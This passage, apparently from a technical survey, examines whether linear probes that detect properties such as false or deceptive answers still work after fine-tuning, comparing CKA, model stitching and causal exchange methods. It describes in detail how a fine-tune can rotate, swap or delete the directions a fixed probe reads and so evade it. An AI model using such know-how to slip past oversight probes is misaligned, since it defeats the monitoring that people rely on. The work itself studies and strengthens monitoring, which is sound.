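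CKA can stay near 1 at the block where a probe stops working and fall close to 0 only at a later block. In the earlier model, one direction has variance 100 and 99 directions have variance 1. Suppose the fine-tuned block 3 deletes the small direction that the probe uses, and the fine-tuned block 6 replaces the large direction with unrelated activity that no later layer uses. CKA is 0.99995 after block 3 and about 0.01 after block 6. An investigator who followed the CKA profile would study block 6, although the probe had already stopped working at block 3.

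### Patching the layers with low CKA

Usama and Chang tested whether the layers that CKA picks out affect behaviour. They gave 17 instruction-tuned models 20 system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message, and compared each model's activations with and without them, rather than comparing a base model with a fine-tune. The prompts specified such things as a persona, a format or safe behaviour. A layer counted as affected if its average CKA was below 0.95.

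For each model, they then took the five layers with the lowest CKA and the five with the highest. They ran the model with a system prompt, replaced the activations at one set of layers with those from a run without the prompt, and measured how much this changed the share of code in the answers to ten programming questions. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers had the larger effect. In the three largest models, the changes were above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

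Usama and Chang take this as evidence that CKA can locate the layers responsible for a behaviour. But the two runs differ most at low-CKA layers, so patching those layers is a bigger intervention. Patching a layer whose activations are nearly the same in both runs can't do much. A fairer test would compare changes of equal size at different layers. As with Chaudhury's swaps, a large effect may also come from the layers below the patched ones.

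The 0.95 threshold is also a problem because Usama and Chang calculated CKA over the tokens of one query at a time, then averaged over 100 queries. For a 30-token query and a width of 4,096, Murphy's approximation gives a CKA of 0.99 even for unrelated random activations. The inflation is presumably much smaller for real activations, since many layers did fall below the threshold, but a layer that scores above it may still have been affected.

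They trained linear probes to tell from the change in activations which of five categories a system prompt belonged to. In the 14 smaller models, accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, although CKA was between 0.88 and 1. A linear probe can therefore classify almost perfectly using differences that barely affect CKA.

The same study compared instructions to refuse harmful requests with one that told the model it had no restrictions. The CKA profiles of the two had an average correlation of 0.997. This does not establish Usama and Chang's conclusion that the two kinds of instruction use the same computational pathways, because CKA with the baseline measures how much the activations have changed but not in which direction. Two opposite changes of equal size could give the same profile.

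### Using a profile alongside a stitch

A CKA profile can help an investigator prepare a stitch and interpret its failures. Comparing every layer of the base model with every layer of the fine-tune shows whether layers at the same depth still match best, which stitching at equal depths assumes. A high score doesn't guarantee that a direct stitch will work, because a rotation leaves CKA at 1 but gives the upper layers activations in the wrong coordinates. The investigator should therefore also measure the distance between the two models' activations without aligning them. If CKA is high and this distance is large, the fine-tune may have rotated, shifted or rescaled its activations, and a stitching layer restricted to such changes would test that. If CKA is low and the distance is large, the stitched model may fail because its upper layers receive unfamiliar input, so the investigator should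 check the text it generates before interpreting a flip.

Agreement between CKA and the distance after the best rotation adds little evidence, even though the two correlated at 0.99 in Usama and Chang's experiments. Neither measure is affected by rotations, so both miss the same changes.

The plain distance can also reduce the number of junctions to test. If it is exactly zero at every token up to layer 5, the two models' activations are identical on these texts up to that point, and the junctions there need no testing. A CKA of 1 doesn't justify skipping them. Where the activations differ, the distances across layers are a poor guide to the flip depth, since Sharma and Trivedi found no correlation between flip depth and the size of activation changes.

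An average over many texts can hide a change that affects only a few, so the investigator should calculate a separate profile for texts where the model shows the behaviour. Separating the text tokens from the position where the answer forms also makes sense, because Laubrock's probes transferred differently at the two.

Using the same recordings, the investigator can fit a probe to the base model at each layer, apply it unchanged to the fine-tune, and correlate the two models' scores across texts. Unlike CKA, this gives full weight to the probed direction, even if the activations vary little along it. Comparing the average scores as well would detect a constant shift, which a correlation misses. The lowest layer at which the scores diverge is a reasonable place to start a finer sweep, though the blocks responsible may be in lower layers.

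## Does compatibility mean the same function or only a linear match?

Researchers often take a successful stitch as a sign that two networks do the same thing, but "the same thing" can mean four different relations. Two models are compatible at a junction if the stitched model performs about as well as the model that supplies its upper layers. They are linearly aligned at a layer if an affine map carries one model's activations closely onto the other's. They are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They share a mechanism if they compute the same intermediate quantities by the same steps, so that changing one of those quantities has the same effect in both.

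The table shows whether the relation at the start of each row guarantees the others.

| Given | Compatibility | Linear alignment | Functional equivalence | Same mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | | No | No | No |
| Linear alignment | Yes, if the match is close enough and the stitching layer applies the aligning map | | No | No |
| Functional equivalence | Only at the final layer | Only at the final layer, if the logits match exactly | | No |
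| Same mechanism | Only if the steps fall at the same depths | Only for the quantities that the mechanism uses | Only on the inputs that the mechanism covers | |

Suppose fine-tuning changes only block 30 of a 32-block model. The base and fine-tuned models have identical activations through block 29, so a forward stitch at block 20 is the same as the fine-tuned model. Compatibility and linear alignment are perfect there, yet the two models give different outputs and compute them differently.

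Suppose two models both compute whether exactly one of two conditions, $a$ and $b$, holds. The first does this in block 3 and the second in block 9, and they use the result in the same way, so they give the same outputs by the same steps. After block 5, however, the second model's activations contain only $a$ and $b$, and no affine map can compute "exactly one of them" from those. A stitch from its lower layers into the first model's upper layers therefore fails. A nonlinear stitching layer could supply the missing step, because the second model's activations must contain enough information for its own upper layers to compute the result.

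A close linear match usually makes a stitch work, because the aligning map gives the upper layers nearly the activations they normally get. But Mai and colleagues found that a tiny error at the junction could grow much larger in the final features, so a stitch may fail even when the match is close.

### A swap and a deletion

Say the residual stream after block 12 has two coordinates. In the base model, the first is +1 when the model will answer falsely and −1 otherwise, and the second is +1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones. All four combinations are equally common. The upper layers use the first coordinate to determine whether the answer is false and the second to determine its language. The fixed probe reads the first coordinate, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, and perfectly separates prompts the model will answer falsely from the rest.

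Fine-tuning then swaps the coordinates and adapts the upper layers, so the model behaves as before. An English prompt that leads to a false answer used to give $(1, -1)$ and now gives $(-1, 1)$. The fixed probe now detects French instead of falsehood, so its accuracy falls to chance, while a refitted probe with $w = (0, 1)$ has perfect accuracy.

If an investigator feeds the fine-tuned lower layers directly into the base model's upper layers, the stitched model answers every French prompt falsely, so it gets half the prompts wrong. A trained affine stitching layer can learn

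$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0,$$

which swaps the coordinates back. The stitched model then behaves exactly like the base model, and the investigator finds full compatibility. The fixed probe also works again if applied after the stitching layer.

The direct stitch fails here only because the base model's upper layers treat the two coordinates differently. If those layers used only the sum of the coordinates, the direct stitch would succeed, but the fixed probe would still fail.

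In another version, fine-tuning sets the first coordinate to zero. The fine-tuned model still gives false answers because it now stores the information at another token position, which the base model's upper layers don't read from. The table compares the two changes, using stitches with fine-tuned lower layers and base upper layers.

| Test | After the swap | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | Chance | Chance |
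| Refitted probe | Perfect | Chance |
| Direct stitch, scored on false answers | Chance | Chance |
| Trained stitch, scored on false answers | Perfect | Chance |
| Direct stitch, scored on language | Chance | Perfect |
| Trained stitch, scored on language | Perfect | Perfect |

An investigator who trained and scored the stitch on the language of the reply would find full compatibility, even though those activations no longer contain the property the probe should detect. This is because the task can be done without the missing coordinate.

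Scoring the stitch on false answers is safer, but correlated data can still hide the deletion. Suppose the two coordinates agree on 90% of the texts used to train the stitching layer, because most false answers are to French prompts. Direct matching would then fill the missing coordinate with 0.8 times the remaining one, and the fixed probe, applied after the stitching layer, would be right on 90% of such texts. Smith and colleagues used coloured digits to exploit the same weakness. A trained stitching layer can undo the change an investigator is looking for, and on correlated data it can appear to restore information that is no longer there.

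### Why one direction is not enough

Almudévar and Ortega call two sets of activations functionally similar if, once either set is known, the other adds no information about the correct answer. They argue that this is equivalent to perfect stitching in both directions, provided that the receiver's upper layers make the best possible use of their input and the stitching layer can be any function.

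They use a single layer of a network to show why both directions matter. The layer's input always stitches into its output, because the layer itself is a suitable map. The reverse can fail, because the layer may have discarded information. The deletion above has the same asymmetry. A map from the base model's two coordinates to the fine-tune's only has to drop the first one, so testing only that direction would miss the loss. No map in the other direction can restore the first coordinate for every prompt.

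Part of this equivalence needs a further condition. A stitching layer can't add information that the source lacks, so the loss will rise if the receiver needs the missing information. But the proof's step from equal loss to equal information is valid when both networks predict the answer perfectly and can fail when they don't. Suppose two networks each get a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each can replace the other in a stitch without increasing the loss, because their guesses are equally accurate. Yet they agree on only 82% of inputs. When they agree, they are right 99% of the time, so the two guesses together give more information than either one alone.

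The version of the theory for limited predictors, which gives the equation for the stitching penalty, avoids this problem because no predictor in it uses both sets of activations at once. A zero penalty in both directions then means that the two sets are equally useful, but they may not contain the same information. An investigator should therefore compare the stitched model's answers with the receiver's on each text, as well as on average.

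Almudévar and Ortega treat a match between activations as the limiting case of functional similarity, where the task is to reconstruct the whole input. To measure the match, they find the best permitted map in each direction between the two sets of activations and take the lower share of variance explained. As this share approached 1 in their experiments, the probability that a stitch kept over 95% of the receiver's accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs with a low share stitched just as well. This is what we would expect if alignment leads to compatibility while compatibility requires only the information that the task uses.

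### What identical outputs guarantee

Two models with identical outputs must be linearly aligned at the final layer, under fairly mild conditions. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove this for the vector that enters the output map. Call that vector $z(x)$ in one model and $z'(x)$ in the other, both of width $d$, and call the output maps $U$ and $U'$. If the logits agree on every input, then

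$$U' z'(x) = U z(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad z'(x) = U'^{+} U z(x) = M z(x).$$

The second step holds because $U'$ has rank $d$. If $U$ also has rank $d$ and the vectors $z(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions, $M$ is invertible. These conditions are plausible for language models, which have far more tokens than dimensions. A bias in the output map adds a constant shift, which makes the relation affine.

The result implies that if a probe on the first model has weights $w$, a probe on the second with weights $M^{-\top} w$ gives every input the same score. A fine-tune whose logits exactly matched the base model's could defeat a fixed probe at the final layer, but not a refitted one. But most probes read earlier layers, where the theorem doesn't apply, and most fine-tunes change the outputs.

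Nearly identical outputs guarantee much less. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose output probabilities can be made arbitrarily close, even though no linear map relates their final vectors. A small case of their construction has four possible answers and two dimensions. The first model puts inputs with answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the north, east, south and west of a circle, and the second swaps the positions for answers 2 and 3. In both models, the output map gives each answer a vector of length 10 that points towards its own inputs, so each model assigns about 99.99% probability to the correct answer.

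A linear probe for "the answer is 1 or 2" works on the first model because north and east lie on one side of a line. In the second model, no line separates north and south from east and west, so even a refitted linear probe fails. Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers that perform similarly well but have substantially different final activations. Lee and Kondor prove that approximate agreement implies approximate alignment, but they require agreement on the logits, and probabilities can be close even when the logits of unlikely answers differ a great deal.

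Below the final layer, a model has even more freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

so the hidden activations can change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$ without any change in the output. They let the weights drift at random among solutions of this kind. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden activations at the start soon failed, although the network's function stayed the same. A fixed probe can therefore fail without any change in behaviour or any training aimed at the probe.

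They also found that how well a linear map predicted one network's hidden activations from another's depended mainly on how much irrelevant information the source network carried, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. For example, suppose we copy a network and give the copy extra neurons that respond to the input but have no outgoing weights. The copy has the same mechanism and outputs as the original, but a linear map from the original may be unable to predict the new neurons' activity.

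Trained networks probably don't use all of this freedom. Braun and colleagues prove that in their linear networks, when the weights are most robust to small random changes, the task determines the hidden activations up to a rotation or reflection. Training that favours robust weights would therefore tend to make activations more alike, but they could still differ by a rotation, which is enough to defeat a fixed probe.

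### Exchanging one quantity at a time

In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) tries to get closer to a shared mechanism by adding causal tests. An ordinary stitching layer only has to find, for each output, one vector that makes the receiver produce that output, as the clustered-noise experiments showed. It can also use directions in the source's activations that don't affect the source's behaviour.

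Model Alignment Search learns a rotation and a scale for each model, written together as $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The rotation gathers the directions that affect behaviour into a few coordinates. The experimenter runs model A on one input and model B on another, and replaces only those coordinates in B's vector:

$$h_B^{\text{new}} = Q_B^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big].$$

The matrix $D$ selects the coordinates to exchange. Model B then continues from the new vector, and the exchange succeeds if B's output is the one expected when the exchanged quantity has A's value and everything else has B's. Training includes exchanges in both directions between the models and exchanges within each model, which makes the rotations less likely to rely on irrelevant directions in the vector space. Grant reports the score for the worst direction of exchange.

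Most of the experiments used small networks trained to count, which see a sequence showing between 1 and 20 objects and have to produce the same number of response symbols. Between recurrent networks with different seeds, an ordinary trained stitch worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map, while the causal exchanges needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour. Grant attributes the difference to the ordinary stitch being free to use irrelevant directions and ignore the receiver's normal variability.

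The method also detected a difference in mechanism between networks that both solved the task. Recurrent networks carry a running count in their hidden state, while transformers recompute the count from the earlier symbols at each step, so changing a transformer's hidden state at one step doesn't change what happens later. Exchanges between the two kinds of network did poorly, although CKA suggested more similarity between their hidden states.

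In a test closer to diagnosing a fine-tuned model, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to be either toxic or nontoxic, with three seeds of each. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. For nontoxic models, it worked about equally well with either kind, so a successful exchange with a nontoxic model would not show that a new model was nontoxic.

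Like trained stitching layers, the method can hide the change that defeated the fixed probe. In the two-coordinate example, its rotations could undo the swap and exchange the coordinates perfectly. This would still show that the moved coordinate plays the same causal role, which a refitted probe can't establish. Grant also acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to exclude all irrelevant activity.

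### Same answers, different mechanisms

Perfect causal scores don't identify a unique mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough to check every candidate subnetwork, and many reproduced the outputs perfectly. Each of these allowed several interpretations. Two different algorithms also passed every exchange test on the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this lack of uniqueness persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

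Separately trained networks can also reach the same answers with different components. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all scored 100% at tracking whether a binary sequence had contained an odd number of ones. The circuit that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Circuits of different sizes may still follow the same steps, so these differences only suggest that the networks compute the answer differently.

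In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their hand-coded transformers sorted the list and checked it, and two used counting to find duplicates. They made 100 variants of each transformer by changing the architecture and weights while keeping the algorithm. All the variants were at least 96% accurate.

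Their test compares linear similarity with a baseline. For each of two models, they make a variant with the same algorithm and check whether it is linearly more similar to its original than to the other model. A score of 0 means the variants are always closer to their originals, and 1 means linear similarity doesn't distinguish the two models. Scores were high for models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. Linear alignment can therefore be evidence about mechanism if the experimenter knows how similar two implementations of one mechanism usually are.

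The same test worked on published language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier research had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models of very different sizes share a mechanism for this task but are not functionally equivalent in general, since the larger ones predict most other text better.

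### Carrying probes between models

An affine map between language models can preserve the property a probe detects, even if the map wasn't trained to do so. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used direct matching to train pairs of maps, one in each direction, with a penalty if mapping activations to the other model and back changed them. They trained probes on Pythia-70M's activations and applied them to Pythia-160M activations that had been mapped to Pythia-70M. Averaged over eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself.

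Other features carried over less evenly. A direction that makes Gemma 2 2B reply in a given language also worked in the 9B model for some languages, but hardly worked for others. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended either to transfer well or to be lost. Deceptiveness is presumably closer to meaning, so the map's average score wouldn't show whether a feature for it had transferred. The Gemma maps raised next-token loss by 8% when the larger model supplied the lower layers and by 39% when the smaller one did, which is another reason to test both directions. Chen and colleagues studied separately trained models of different sizes, so their maps had to correct for larger differences than a map between a base model and its fine-tune usually would.

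Tsatsos moved probes from base models to their successors, and they worked without a map. The size of the rotation didn't predict the effect on the probe. On the prompts used to develop the probes, AUC changed by at most 0.011 in the distilled models, which had rotated by 30° to 35°. The largest change, a gain of 0.027, came in a chat model that had rotated only 17°. Tsatsos's explanation is that a probe's score depends only on movement along $w$, so rotation at right angles to $w$ doesn't affect it. Lee and Kondor make this precise by treating two activations as the same if every probe in a chosen set gives them the same score, which for a single probe means comparing only that probe's scores.

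The probes' scores shifted even though AUC stayed stable. At the original threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models.

Earlier work that Tsatsos cites found similar results for other ordinary fine-tunes. Shrivastava and Holtzman found in 2025 that base-model probes often work on instruction-tuned versions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2024 that a direction for detecting hidden triggers transferred between backdoored models with the same base, but not between models with different bases. These results are evidence that closely related models are linearly aligned along the probed directions, but they don't show that this alignment survives in a fine-tune selected because it evades a probe.

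Leask and Al Moubayed studied cases where base-model probes transfer badly to a fine-tune. They expressed a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, with little loss in performance, and report that affine changes to the activations don't affect such probes. Using these probes, they found that some of the poor transfer came from simple transformations of parts of the activation space, and that the space's structure had changed less than other methods suggested.

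The swap shows how such a description can help. In the base model, the two kinds of prompt that draw false answers give $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and half their sum is the probe direction, $(1, 0)$. In the fine-tune, the same prompts give $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Half their sum is $(0, 1)$, the direction of the refitted probe, so the investigator can find that direction without fitting a new classifier. Like a trained stitching layer, a probe that is unaffected by affine changes can recover the property but can't show that the fixed probe has failed, so the investigator needs to run both probes.

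### Reading the results together

The next table combines four tests at the probe's layer, assuming the base model and the fine-tune both still show the behaviour. The stitches put fine-tuned lower layers under base upper layers, and the investigator scores them on the behaviour itself with held-out prompts. The trained stitch joins the two with an affine layer.

The fixed probe, refitted probe, direct stitch and trained stitch can each work or fail, but only nine of the 16 combinations should occur. If the fixed probe works, a refitted one can work too, and if the direct stitch works, a trained stitching layer can match it by leaving the activations unchanged. Any other combination suggests poor training or too little data. No combination identifies the block responsible, because changes in early and late blocks can depend on each other.

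| Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Direct stitch | Trained stitch | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Works | The fine-tune doesn't evade the probe at this layer. It may still compute the property differently. |
| Works | Works | Fails | Works | The probed direction still works. Something else that the base model's upper layers need has changed, and an affine map can correct it. |
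| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | The probed direction still works, but the upper layers also need something that an affine map can't supply. |
| Fails | Works | Works | Works | The property has moved or its scores have shifted, but the base model's upper layers can still use it. They don't rely on the probed direction alone. |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Works | An affine change, such as a swap or rotation, could explain the evasion. The trained stitch may have repaired it. |
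| Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | The property is still linearly readable, but an affine map can't put everything the upper layers need into a form they can use. |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Works | The base model's upper layers can use information that the linear probe misses. It may be nonlinear or at another token position, or they may compute the property themselves. |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | The affine map may have made hidden information usable, or the stitching layer may have learned a correlated cue. Prompts that separate the cue from the behaviour can test this. |
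| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The property may be missing from this layer. A nonlinear classifier and probes at other token positions can test this. |
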